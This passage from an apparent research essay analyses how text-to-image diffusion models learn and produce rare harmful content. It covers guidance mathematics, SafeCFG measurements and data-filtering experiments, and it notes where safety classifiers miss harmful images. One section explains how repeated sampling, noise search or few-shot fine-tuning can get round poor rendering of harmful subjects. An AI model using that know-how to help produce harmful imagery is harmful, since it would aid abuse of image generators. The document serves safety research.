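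To test this, they left the network unchanged and searched for better starting noise. Their method, SeedSelect, generates an image, compares it with three to five reference photographs, and adjusts the starting noise to make the image more like them. It repeats this until the match stops improving, which takes one to four minutes on one GPU. For the rarest ImageNet classes, human raters preferred SeedSelect's images in 69 percent of comparisons, preferred those from a fine-tuned version of the model in 16 percent, and chose neither in 15 percent. Image quality and variety stayed close to those of the original model.

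This is good evidence that the model could draw many subjects it usually got wrong, but it doesn't prove that the network had stored them all. The starting noise consists of thousands of numbers, and the search could have used them to pass information from the reference photographs into the image. If that were the whole explanation, the method should also work for subjects the model had almost never encountered, but Samuel and colleagues report poor images for concepts with just a few training examples. The method therefore seems to depend on something the network learned from its training data.

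How well a model draws a concept probably depends more on the number of examples than on their share of the dataset. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images from which a model can recognisably imitate a concept. In a collection of 2 billion images, a harmful category that makes up one image in 100,000 has 20,000 examples. This is above the level at which Samuel and colleagues found widespread failures, so a model can have enough examples to learn content that makes up a very small share of its dataset.

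### What newer models do

Outsiders can't repeat this count for most newer models because their developers don't publish the training data. *CuRe* (2025) counts how often the captions in Stable Diffusion 1.5's public training data name particular cultural artifacts, including foods, celebrations, art and buildings. Many of the works of art and buildings are named very rarely. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1[dev] show similar correlations with human judgments, so *CuRe* infers that these artifacts are rare in their training data too, though no one could check the data itself.

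*Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) tests five commercial image generators on 30 architectural prompts, with four images per prompt, and finds that rarity is linked to lower accuracy. DALL-E 3 got all four images right for 40 percent of the prompts, the highest rate, and Adobe Firefly and Midjourney did so for 27 percent. Imagen 3 got all four wrong for 20 percent of the prompts, and Microsoft's generator did so for 63 percent. Rare styles and building elements were still a problem for these commercial products, although some of the products were no longer new when the study appeared.

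Other recent work concerns rare combinations of common things. Jiang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, argue that models fail on these combinations because training strongly associates an object with its usual attributes. The model may have learned both the object and the unusual attribute, but it tends to generate the usual pairing. *ADAPT* (2026) gives "a horned bearded spotted raccoon smiling" as an example on which several earlier methods failed.

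Researchers can often improve images of rare content without retraining the model. According to *RADIANCE* (2026), a method called R2F replaces the rare words in a prompt with related, more common ones, then returns to the original prompt at chosen denoising steps. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) makes the stronger claim in its title and supports it with side-by-side comparisons against FLUX-dev, for prompts such as a flower-patterned dumpling. Such comparisons can show that an altered procedure improves a model's output, but not how often it succeeds across all rare requests.

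Automatic scores are a poor substitute for counting correct images. Many researchers use CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a text. *MV-RAG* (2025), a paper on images of objects from several viewpoints, finds that CLIP gives almost the same score to a rare object's specific name and to its general category. An image of any dog might therefore score well for a rare breed. In one case, CLIP rated an inaccurate image above a real picture of the object. Safety classifiers could have a similar weakness if they were trained on few examples of a rare harmful category. A tester would then find few harmful images partly because the classifier had missed them.

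### Reaching images that ordinary sampling seldom produces

In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model can generate the kinds of images it rarely produces. They used ImageNet and defined rarity within each class, so a rare image might show a water tower from an unusual angle or against an unusual background. To measure rarity, they fitted a Gaussian to each class in an image classifier's feature space. An image's hardness score is its negative log-likelihood under that Gaussian, so unusual images score high. They didn't use the diffusion model's own likelihood estimates because these didn't match human judgment or other measures of rarity.

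Without guidance, the model produced rare and common images in much the same proportions as in the real data. Sehwag and colleagues added two forms of guidance at each denoising step. One pushed the image toward a higher hardness score, and the other kept it realistic, using a classifier trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. Strong guidance toward higher hardness scores produced distorted images when used without the classifier.

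They compared how many days one GPU would need to produce 5,000 images in each range of hardness:

| Hardness score | Ordinary sampling | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 200–240 | 1.99 days | 1.88 days |
| 240–280 | 5.74 days | 2.03 days |
| 280–320 | 16.79 days | 2.78 days |

With ordinary sampling, the hardest images in the table took about eight times as long to produce as the easiest, but with guidance they took only about one and a half times as long. The network's parameters were the same in both cases, so the model could already produce the rare images and guidance only made them more frequent.

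The model might have memorised the few rare images in its training set. To check, Sehwag and colleagues compared 50,000 guided images with 1.2 million training images. The average distance to the nearest training image was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real images that the model hadn't been trained on. This gap overstates the evidence against memorisation, because unusual images are far from their neighbours by definition. Sehwag and colleagues also examined the 500 closest pairs by eye and found variations but no copies, which is more convincing.

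The experiment's results may not apply to rare harmful content. A water tower seen from an odd angle shares most of its features with thousands of other water towers, whereas a rare harmful category might share much less with the rest of the data. The results do show that a model's low rate of producing an image under ordinary sampling is no evidence that it cannot produce that image.

### Why poor rendering is not a safeguard

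Even if a model usually draws a rare harmful subject badly, a user can generate many images and keep the best. If half of the attempts succeed, as they did on average for the rare classes that Samuel and colleagues tested, ten attempts give a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 5 percent, 59 attempts give a 95 percent chance. The average may include subjects that the model almost never draws correctly, but a user with access to the model's parameters can also search for starting noise that works. Samuel and colleagues also mention Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, two methods that teach a model a new subject from a few reference images in 30 to 60 minutes on one GPU.

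An image can also be harmful without being accurate. Samuel and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the classifier put it in the right class out of 1,000. A model that generates the wrong type of rifle fails that test but still produces a picture of a weapon. Accuracy matters more for some harms, such as fake pictures of a particular person. A model whose training data includes only a few photographs of someone may well be unable to reproduce their likeness from a name alone.

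Extreme rarity therefore offers some protection, at least against users who only type prompts. But it makes harmless images of equally rare subjects just as hard to generate, and the protection depends on the size of the dataset. If a developer trains the next model on ten times as many images with the same harmful share, that model will have ten times as many examples of every rare harmful category to learn from.

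## How prompts and guidance make rare content likely

A prompt narrows the model's output to the small share of images that fit it. Most samplers also apply guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence. Either step can make content that is very rare in the training data the usual result.

### A separate target for each caption

In each training step, the network receives a noisy image together with its caption, so the denoising loss measures how good the estimate is for that caption. The bound that connects this loss to the forward KL divergence holds for each caption separately. Over the whole training set, the loss bounds an average of divergences:

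sum over captions c of (share of c in the data) × KL(real images with caption c ‖ model's images for c).

This sum is zero only if the model matches the data for every caption. Each caption has its own share of harmful images, so there is no single share for the model to reproduce.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 training images is harmful. One kind of caption occurs once in 20,000 images, and 90 percent of the images with that kind of caption are harmful. A model that fits this data perfectly will return a harmful image 90 percent of the time when prompted with such a caption.

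Now suppose the model returns harmful images only 1 percent of the time for this caption and is otherwise perfect. The forward KL for the caption is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.82 nats.

This large penalty applies to only one image in 20,000, so it raises the average over the dataset by about 0.00019 nats. The training program still applies the full correction whenever it draws one of these images, which would happen about 1,280 times in a run as long as that of Friedrich and colleagues.

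Captions also increase the penalty for the omission. The change above cuts the harmful share of the whole output from 10 to about 5.6 in 100,000. For a model trained without captions, the same cut would raise the forward KL by about 0.000014 nats, a thirteenth as much. Captions concentrate the error on a few images where the model is badly wrong, and the forward KL penalizes that more heavily than a slight error spread over all images.

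People may type some kinds of prompts more or less often than similar captions appear in the training data. If one prompt in 100 were of the kind in this example, about 0.9 percent of a perfect model's output would be harmful, 90 times the share in the data. Friedrich and colleagues report a 17-fold amplification from training data to output, but much of it comes from their mix of prompts, most of which were adversarial.

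### What classifier-free guidance amplifies

A model with exact scores would need only the caption. Real models often produce poor images that follow the prompt loosely, and the usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the network makes two estimates of the clean image, D₁ with the prompt and D₀ with an empty prompt. The sampler combines them as

guided estimate = D₀ + w × (D₁ − D₀).

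With a guidance weight w of 1, the guided estimate is the ordinary estimate D₁. With a larger w, the sampler moves further in the direction that the prompt shifts the estimate. One network can make the estimates both with and without the prompt if the developer also trains it with empty captions.

Classifier-free guidance gets its name from an earlier method that used a separate classifier. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the scores with and without the prompt is the gradient of log p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the probability an ideal classifier would give to caption c after seeing the noisy image x. At each noise level, guidance therefore corresponds to multiplying the density of x by p(c|x) to the power w − 1. Images from which the caption is easy to guess become more likely, whether or not they are harmful, and the others become less likely.

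Guidance makes harmful images less likely when the prompt didn't ask for them and more likely when it did. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 images with a caption about teapots is harmful because someone attached the caption to the wrong picture. The ideal classifier might give the teapot caption a probability of 0.5 for a normal picture but only 0.001 for the mislabelled one. With w = 2, the odds of the harmful image fall by a factor of 500, to about one in 5 million.

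For the caption in the earlier example, the odds of a harmful image start at 9 to 1. This caption accounts for 45 percent of all harmful images, so the ideal classifier assigns it a probability of about 0.45 when given a harmful image. The harmless images with this caption might also be common under other captions, so that the classifier assigns it a probability of only 0.05 when given one of them. At w = 2, the odds then rise to 81 to 1, and the harmful share rises from 90 to 98.8 percent. Even a model with exact scores would therefore produce a larger share of harmful images for this caption than the data contain.

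The second result depends on which images are more specific to the caption. If the harmless images appeared under no other caption, the probability of the caption given one of those images would be 1, and guidance would lower the harmful share to about 80 percent. Guidance strengthens the content that distinguishes a caption from all others. This is usually what the user asked for, but it isn't always the most common content under that caption.

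### What researchers have proved about guidance

These figures assume that the guided sampler draws from the reweighted density, but it does so only approximately. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, explain that the reweighted densities at different noise levels are inconsistent, because reweighting the clean images and then adding noise gives a different distribution from adding noise first and then reweighting. The sampler pushes each image toward higher values of the reweighted density at every step, which can exaggerate the effect of the reweighting, lose whole modes and oversaturate the colours.

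*Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (Li and Jiao, 2025) proves a more limited result about the guided process itself. The result concerns the reciprocal 1/p(c|x), which is large when image x hardly fits caption c. Without guidance, the expected value of this reciprocal stays constant as the sampler removes noise. Guidance moves the image in the direction that reduces the reciprocal fastest, so it lowers the expected value at every moment. The decrease is larger where the scores with and without the prompt differ more.

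Rare images that hardly fit the caption account for nearly all of this average of 1/p(c|x). Pure noise contains no information about the caption, so at the start of sampling p(c|x) equals the caption's share of the data. For a caption that occurs once in 20,000 images, 1/p(c|x) is then 20,000. The average is still 20,000 for finished images sampled without guidance, even though 1/p(c|x) is only about 2 for the typical harmful image in the example and 20 for the harmless one. The theorem is therefore better evidence that guidance suppresses mismatched images than that it strengthens the requested content in typical ones.

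Guidance also doesn't improve every image. Li and Jiao generated 20 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and scored them with an image classifier. At every guidance strength below 10, some guided images matched their category less well than their unguided counterparts, although the average reciprocal of the classifier's probability for the category improved as guidance grew stronger. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, extend the theorem to guidance toward a reward, but they still consider it an open question which distribution classifier-free guidance samples from.

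### Why unguided models produce outliers

Guidance also makes images look better, and a closer match with the prompt only partly explains why. Karras and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training objective, which makes a model assign probability even to regions where training images are sparse. The model learns these regions poorly, and the images it generates there are strange or broken.

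An example with points on a plane illustrates this. Each of two classes forms a thin shape that branches like a tree. Each shape consists of 1,016 small bell-shaped clusters, so the true density and score can be calculated everywhere. A small network trained to match the true scores then generated points from one class. Without guidance, many points landed well outside the branches, where the true density is almost zero.

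The training points came directly from the known distribution, so neither a small dataset nor noise in the training target explains these outliers. The experiment supports the idea that a network with limited capacity spreads its density too widely, but it doesn't test the other part of the explanation, that real models have too few examples of unusual images.

Classifier-free guidance at w = 4 removed the outliers. It also kept points away from the border with the other class and left whole branches empty. A stronger preference for the right class explains the empty branches but not why the remaining points moved closer to the middle of the branches.

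Karras and colleagues attribute the second effect to a difference in quality between the two estimates. Without a prompt, the network has to cover all classes at once, and usually only a small part of its training goes to this task. Its density is therefore even more spread out than the density with the prompt. The ratio of the prompted density to the unprompted one falls with distance from the real data, so a sampler that raises this ratio pulls images toward the data. FID scores for one ImageNet model confirm that the estimate without a class is much worse, at 11.67 compared with 2.56 when the network received the class.

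### Guiding a model with a worse version of itself

If the difference in quality removes outliers, a sampler should be able to remove them without exaggerating the prompt. Karras and colleagues' method for this, autoguidance, uses the same formula but takes D₀ from a smaller, less trained version of the model that receives the same prompt. Both versions tend to make similar mistakes, but the weaker one's are larger, so moving away from its estimate corrects some of the main model's errors.

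On the branching shapes, the weaker network had half as many features per layer and an eighth of the training steps. Autoguidance with w = 3 kept the points close to the branches without systematically dropping any of them. On ImageNet images 512 pixels wide, the FID fell from 2.56 without guidance to 2.23 with classifier-free guidance and 1.34 with autoguidance, after a search for the best settings. The weaker model added only 3.6 percent to the training compute. Autoguidance doesn't need a prompt, so it also works on a model that takes none, where it lowered the FID from 11.67 to 3.86.

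Karras and colleagues also tested whether the two versions have to share the same weakness. They damaged a well-trained model by randomly switching off 5 percent of its internal signals (dropout), which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. When they guided it with a copy that had 10 percent dropout, the FID fell to 2.55. Guidance also undid nearly all the damage when both copies received extra input noise, but it didn't help when one copy had dropout and the other had extra noise. These results are good evidence that the method works by cancelling shared errors.

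Later methods try to avoid training a second model. *Self-Guidance* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's estimates for the same image at the current noise level and at a slightly higher one. More noise blurs the distribution and fills the gaps between clusters. If the density at some point falls sharply as the noise decreases, an image there is probably an artifact, and the sampler pushes it away. In the paper's simplest example, the real data lie at −1 and 1, but the partly denoised samples include many near 0. The method suppresses those and strengthens the two real peaks. With too much guidance, samples in a two-dimensional test began to drift away from the real data. On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the method improved the FID and reduced errors such as malformed hands.

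Gu and Hou (2025), in *In-situ Autoguidance*, use the main model with dropout switched on as the weaker version. Their measurements show no benefit, although they present the method as a strong baseline that needs no extra training. FID was 2.57 with this guidance and 2.56 without guidance, and a second measure of the distance from real images worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. Karras and colleagues had also found that artificially degrading an undamaged model didn't produce a useful guide.

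### Why removing outliers can leave rare harmful images

An outlier in these experiments is an image unlike anything in the training data, but a rare harmful image can be realistic and come from a cluster that the model has learned well. The two-hill example shows how differently guidance can affect these two kinds of image.

Self-guidance would remove samples from the gap between the hills and leave the size of the small hill nearly unchanged. If the hills are well separated and equally wide, moderate extra noise lowers both peaks by the same factor. The ratio of the original density to the noisier one is then the same at both peaks, so self-guidance scales them equally.

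The effect of autoguidance depends on what the weaker model has learned. Suppose the main model gives the small, harmful hill its correct share of 1 percent, but the weaker model gives it only 0.1 percent. At w = 2, the formula multiplies the small hill by 10 and leaves the large one almost unchanged, so the harmful share rises to about 9 percent. If the weaker model instead gave the small hill 2 percent, the harmful share would fall to about 0.5 percent. These numbers again assume that the sampler follows the reweighted density. A weak model may well miss a rare category that a stronger one has learned, and autoguidance could then make that category more common. Karras and colleagues measured the quality and variety of the whole output, so their results don't show which case occurs more often.

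Classifier-free guidance reduces the variety of generated images. Karras and colleagues saw it simplify the style and layout of images from DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model, toward a standard depiction of the prompt. This should make unrelated harmful images less likely when the prompt is harmless, but when the prompt asks for harmful content, the standard depiction is itself harmful.

The effect of guidance probably also depends on the noise level at which it is applied. Several groups have preserved more variety by weakening guidance at high noise levels, where an image's cluster is still undecided. Applying guidance only at lower noise levels should therefore change each cluster's share of the generated images less, while still removing many artifacts.

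### Measurements of harmful output

Pan, Zha and colleagues (2024), in *SafeCFG*, measured how harmful output changes with the strength of ordinary classifier-free guidance. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompts from I2P, a public set intended to test for inappropriate images. A classifier called NudeNet checked the results for nudity, and another called Q16 checked for illegal activity and violence. They also measured the FID on ordinary prompts:

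| Guidance scale | Nudity | Illegal activity | Violence | FID, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 29% | 39% | 30.3 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 35% | 43% | 9.3 |
| 3.0 | 53% | 34% | 44% | 9.8 |
| 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 43% | 11.4 |
| 6.0 | 56% | 35% | 44% | 12.9 |
| 7.5 | 61% | 36% | 45% | 14.2 |
| 9.0 | 60% | 37% | 45% | 15.5 |

In their formula, a scale of 0 still uses the prompt but adds no guidance, so it corresponds to w = 1. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) gives 7.5 as the default scale for this model, though papers differ on whether "scale" means w or w − 1.

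The nudity rate rose more than fivefold between no guidance and a guidance scale of 7.5, and most of the increase came by 3.0. Some of the initial rise may reflect better drawing, since the FID also improved sharply between 0 and 1.5, and NudeNet may miss nudity in a badly drawn body. But the nudity rate doubled between 1.5 and 7.5 while the FID got worse, so guidance probably also strengthened the content itself, as the formula implies it will when a user requests it.

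The rates for illegal activity and violence rose by only 6 or 7 percentage points over the same range. Perhaps guidance has less effect on these categories, or Q16 reacts to features already present without guidance. The results come from one model released in 2022, and Pan and colleagues give no margins of error.

No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for harmless prompts, for which Pan and colleagues report only image quality. Guidance could plausibly remove harmful images that nobody asked for, but this has not been tested. Testing it would be difficult because such images are rare, and the classifier's false alarms would far outnumber them.

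Developers can also point guidance away from a description of harmful content, as in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). But users of an open model run the sampler themselves and can choose both the prompt and the guidance weight.

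## What removing harmful images from the training data achieves

A developer who deletes harmful images before training keeps the denoising loss but changes the distribution that minimises it. Suppose a classifier catches a fraction r of the harmful images and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones. After the developer deletes everything flagged, the harmful share of the remaining data is

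h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)].

If 1.21 percent of the training images are harmful, and filtering removes 95 percent of those along with 5 percent of the harmless images, the harmful share falls to about 0.06 percent. An ideal model would then produce harmful images at that rate. A collection that started with a billion images would still contain about 600,000 harmful ones.

Filtering changes the target separately for each caption. If some harmless images with a given caption remain after filtering, they become the target for that caption. If none remain, the loss doesn't determine what the model should draw, and the output depends on how the network generalises from other captions, which only experiments can show.

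### A controlled experiment

*No Safe Dose* is the most direct test of filtering so far. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven datasets that differed only in size and harmful share. They started from 7.94 million captioned images, of which LlavaGuard flagged 96,000. To raise the harmful share to 5 and 9.6 percent, they added duplicates of the flagged images. They then generated 10,000 images from each model, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 adversarial prompts for each of nine harmful categories. LlavaGuard gave these unsafe rates:

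| Training images | Harmful share | Harmful images | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000, with duplicates | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000, with duplicates | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Friedrich's first listed affiliation is Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux and supplied some of the computing resources. The training images were synthetic and came from two collections of Flux images and one of Midjourney images. The group has released its models, safety labels and generated images to researchers, so others can check the results.

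### How much the flagged images add

Among the four large datasets, the unsafe rate rises with the share of harmful images, but the increases get smaller. Raising the share from 0 to 1.2 percent adds about 4 percentage points to the unsafe rate, while raising it from 5 to 9.6 percent adds less than 1.

To check how much of this was chance, Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the clean data and five on data that was 1.21 percent harmful, then generated images from each model with five sampling seeds. The average unsafe rates ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 percent for the clean models and from 21.6 to 22.0 percent for the others. The ranges don't overlap, so the effect is very probably real. But the clean models vary so much that a gap of 2 or 3 points between two single training runs is weak evidence.

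The size of this spread is uncertain. In both grids of results, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers, which suggests a copying error. Two clean models from a later set of runs agreed almost exactly.

Friedrich and colleagues also fitted a saturating curve to the seven results. It levels off at about 27 percent and reaches half its total rise at a harmful share of 1.2 percent. They infer that uncurated data already has half the maximum effect. The fit supports this less strongly than its R² of 0.94 suggests. The curve has four adjustable parameters and the datasets have only four different harmful shares, so it can pass through the average result at each share, and 0.94 is the highest R² any curve could reach with these results. The halfway point would also be above 1.2 percent if the fit left out the two smaller datasets with a 1.21 percent share, which had higher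 unsafe rates than the large one.

The clean model, trained without the flagged images, still had an unsafe rate of 16.6 percent. This was 4.1 points lower than the rate of the model trained with them, so the flagged images account for only about a fifth of that model's unsafe output. The 17-fold amplification that Friedrich and colleagues report doesn't measure this effect. Much of it comes from their adversarial prompts, and the same calculation would give the clean model an infinite amplification, because the flagged share of its training data was zero.

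Filtering the original dataset cuts the unsafe rate on adversarial prompts by 4.5 points, or 20 percent. The claimed reduction of about 10 points, or 35 percent, comes from comparing the clean model, at 18.3 percent, with a model trained on a dataset with 5 percent harmful images, at 28.2 percent. Friedrich and colleagues created that dataset by duplicating flagged images.

### Proportion, count and exposure

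If the share of harmful images stays the same, a developer with ten times as much data has ten times as many of them. Friedrich and colleagues used the smaller datasets to test whether this absolute number matters. With the share fixed at 1.21 percent, cutting the data from 8 million to 1 million images changed the unsafe rate by less than a percentage point, which wasn't statistically significant. The model trained on 100,000 images did worse, perhaps because the data had too little variety for it to learn well in general. When they instead kept the same 96,000 harmful images and removed most of the harmless ones, the rate rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. They conclude that the proportion of harmful images matters rather than the number.

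However, all seven models trained for the same number of steps, and each processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats. At a harmful share of 1.21 percent, about 310,000 of these were harmful regardless of dataset size, compared with about 2.5 million at a share of 9.6 percent. The main experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the proportion of harmful images in a model's training data from the effect of how many it processed, counting repeats.

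Friedrich and colleagues addressed this problem with an additional run, training a model on data with a harmful share of 0.6 percent for twice as many steps. Its unsafe rate barely changed, from 18.4 percent at the halfway point to 18.8 percent at the end. By then, the model had seen about as many harmful images as the model trained on the 1.21 percent data for half as long, which had a rate of 20.0 percent in this test. The difference of 1.2 points only weakly supports the conclusion about proportion, because the tests used 4,000 prompts, which puts its standard error at up to about 0.9 points, and there was only one run at 0.6 percent.

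### Which prompts and categories respond

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model had an unsafe rate of about 1 percent, and the model with the most harmful training data had the lowest, at 0.5 percent. This sample is too small to establish Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that contamination is invisible to ordinary users. The clean model produced 12 flagged images and the model trained on the original data produced 9, so the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 0.9 points. The test would probably have missed an increase of half a point, which would mean 5,000 extra harmful images a day for a service that generates a million a day.

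For adversarial prompts, the effect varies by category. The last three columns below give the percentage of all 10,000 generated images that LlavaGuard placed in each category, for three of the training datasets:

| Category | Share of the 96,000 flagged training images | 0% harmful | 1.21% harmful | 9.6% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71 | 4.54 | 5.07 |
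| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98 | 5.47 | 7.11 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39 | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.99 |
| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Weapons and drugs make up the largest part of the flagged training images but add only 0.8 points to the output. Nudity adds 1.8 points, nearly half of the total increase. A developer with limited resources should therefore consider each category's effect on the output as well as its size.

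Friedrich and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for content with a specific appearance, such as nudity, and less well for content that depends on context, such as humiliation. This is hard to judge for the rarest categories because the training data repeats their images so many times. Only about 200 of the flagged images show self-harm. To reach a harmful share of 9.6 percent, they added equal numbers of duplicates from all nine categories, so each self-harm image appeared several hundred times. The small rise in that category might reflect the lack of variety among these images rather than the importance of context.

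Filtering had no visible effect on average quality. The clean model's FID on ordinary captions was 28.1, compared with 27.9 for the model trained on the original data. The two models also scored similarly on how well images matched their prompts and on predicted human preference. A model three times as large, with 3.6 billion parameters, had similar unsafe rates of 16.3 percent with clean data and 19.7 percent with the original data.

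These quality scores would not reveal damage to a small category of legitimate images, such as medical photographs. Labelling the images with LlavaGuard also took about 370 GPU-hours, while the 21 training runs in the original experiments averaged about 120 GPU-hours each. Labelling would take a smaller fraction of the total compute for larger models, because the compute it needs depends on the number of images and not on the size of the model trained on them.

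### What the filters miss

A dataset with no flagged images isn't necessarily free of harmful ones. Friedrich and colleagues ran all four classifiers on their synthetic images and on 1.5 million real web photographs from MONET, a curated public collection. The classifiers flagged these shares:

| Classifier | Synthetic images | Web photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 1.72% | 1.07% |
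| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.43% | 1.18% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 12.76% | 3.38% |

The classifiers agree more closely on the photographs, but the highest share flagged is still more than three times the lowest. At least one classifier flagged 6.1 percent of the photographs, although none of MONET's own safety scores for them is above 0.5. Because MONET is curated, an unselected web collection could contain a larger share of harmful images.

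At least one other classifier flagged 14.7 percent of the synthetic images that LlavaGuard passed as safe, though in most of these cases only LlamaGuard-3 did. Two or more of the other classifiers flagged about 80,000 of the images LlavaGuard passed. If that majority is right, LlavaGuard missed nearly as many harmful images as the 96,000 it caught.

Buyers usually have even less information about filters for child sexual abuse images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that they typically can't find out how often a classifier misses AI-generated abuse images, or whether it learned from real abuse images or from indirect signs such as nudity and apparent age. A classifier that relies on indirect signs can miss images in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit.

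### What remains after filtering

The clean model's residual unsafe rate was 16.6 percent, much larger than the 4.1 points that the flagged images added. Friedrich and colleagues trained further models to find out why. They varied the filter, the source of the images and the text encoder:

| Filter and images | Number of images | Text encoder | Residual unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, synthetic | 7.85 million | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
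| LlavaGuard, synthetic | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 15.3% |
| All four classifiers, synthetic | 6.69 million | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| All four classifiers, synthetic | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 13.8% |
| LlavaGuard, real photographs | 1.49 million | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| LlavaGuard, synthetic | 7.85 million | CLIP | 14.7% |
| LlavaGuard, synthetic | 7.85 million | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

Missed harmful images could explain part of the residual rate. Friedrich and colleagues argue that they can't explain most of it, because a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0 percent of the clean dataset. This argument is weak on its own, since their main experiment found that a harmful share of 1.21 percent adds about 4 points, so a remaining share of 1 percent could add about 3. The rate also fell by about 3 points when they deleted every image that any of the four classifiers had flagged, although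 a fall that small could be chance variation between training runs. The 13.6 percent rate that remained under this strictest filter is better evidence, because missed images alone could explain it only if all four classifiers missed the same harmful images in large numbers.

The model trained on real photographs shows that synthetic data isn't the only cause. Its higher rate is hard to interpret, though, because the photographs also differ from the synthetic images in subjects, captions and dataset size. Friedrich and colleagues didn't train a model on the unfiltered photographs, so the study can't show how much filtering helps with real images.

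The text encoder also affects the residual rate. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers trained to unlearn unsafe content. With the filtered data, replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP lowered the rate from 14.7 to 9.6 percent, with almost no change in image quality. With the original data, the rate fell from 18.5 to 13.0 percent. Filtering lowered the rate by 3.4 to 4.1 points with each of the three encoders, so a developer who combines both measures gets most of the benefit of each.

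In another test, Friedrich and colleagues looked for a single direction in T5-Gemma's output that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. They averaged the encodings of 400 prompts of each kind, used the difference between the averages as the direction, and removed the component along it while generating images. The unsafe rate went from 15.6 to 16.8 percent, a change within the margin of error. They infer that the image network is largely responsible, because it can combine elements of harmless images into harmful ones. But an encoder can represent a request for violence in many directions, so removing one may leave the request intact. The SafeCLIP result shows that changing the whole encoder does have an effect.

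Part of the residual rate may also come from classifier errors. After 25,000 training steps, one clean model had an unsafe rate of 33.5 percent, higher than the 25.4 percent of a fully trained model whose training data was 9.6 percent harmful. The clean model's rate fell to 15.6 percent by step 100,000. A model is unlikely to be better at depicting violence or nudity early in training than later, so LlavaGuard was probably flagging distorted images. Friedrich and colleagues report that another model's images degraded into artifacts that triggered the classifier. Human reviewers would have to check the clean model's flagged images to establish how many are harmful.

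### Fine-tuning on harmless images

Developers usually fine-tune a model before release, often on a small set of attractive images. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven of their main models on about 3,100 such images from a collection called Alchemist. All four classifiers had rated every image safe, but the unsafe rate of every model rose:

| Harmful share of the original training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase, in points |
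|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1.21% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

The clean model remained the safest, but fine-tuning cut its advantage over the model trained on the original data by about two-thirds, from 4 points to 1.3. The clean model with SafeCLIP also got worse, from 9.2 to 18.6 percent, though it was still safer than the fine-tuned clean model with T5-Gemma.

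Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic images, so more of the requested harmful content became recognisable. Overtraining is another possible cause, because the 20,000 fine-tuning steps repeated each image about 1,600 times. The same schedule filled the SafeCLIP model's images with artifacts, so its results above come from a shorter one. But with T5-Gemma, the clean model's rate also rose by 8.7 points after only 1,000 steps, so extreme repetition isn't necessary for the effect. The experiment used only one fine-tuning dataset, and others could have a different effect.

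### Is the effect due to maximum likelihood?

To explain why the proportion of harmful images matters, Friedrich and colleagues appeal to maximum likelihood. A simple calculation shows that their results are broadly what this explanation predicts. Suppose a certain kind of caption is k times as common among harmful images as among harmless ones. The harmful share of images with this caption is then

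kh / (kh + 1 − h).

If k is 50, this share is 38 percent when h is 1.21 percent, 72 percent when h is 5 percent and 84 percent when h is 9.6 percent. It rises quickly and then levels off, as the measured unsafe rate does. The share depends on the proportion of harmful images, not their number. For a caption that is much rarer among harmful images than harmless ones, k is far below 1 and the share stays close to zero, which fits the results for harmless prompts.

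The same formula gives zero when h is zero, so it can't account for the residual unsafe rate. Agreement with the formula also doesn't distinguish maximum likelihood from other objectives with the same optimum, such as the reverse KL, because they predict the same curve. Testing the objective itself would have required models trained on the same data with different objectives, but all of the models used the same one.

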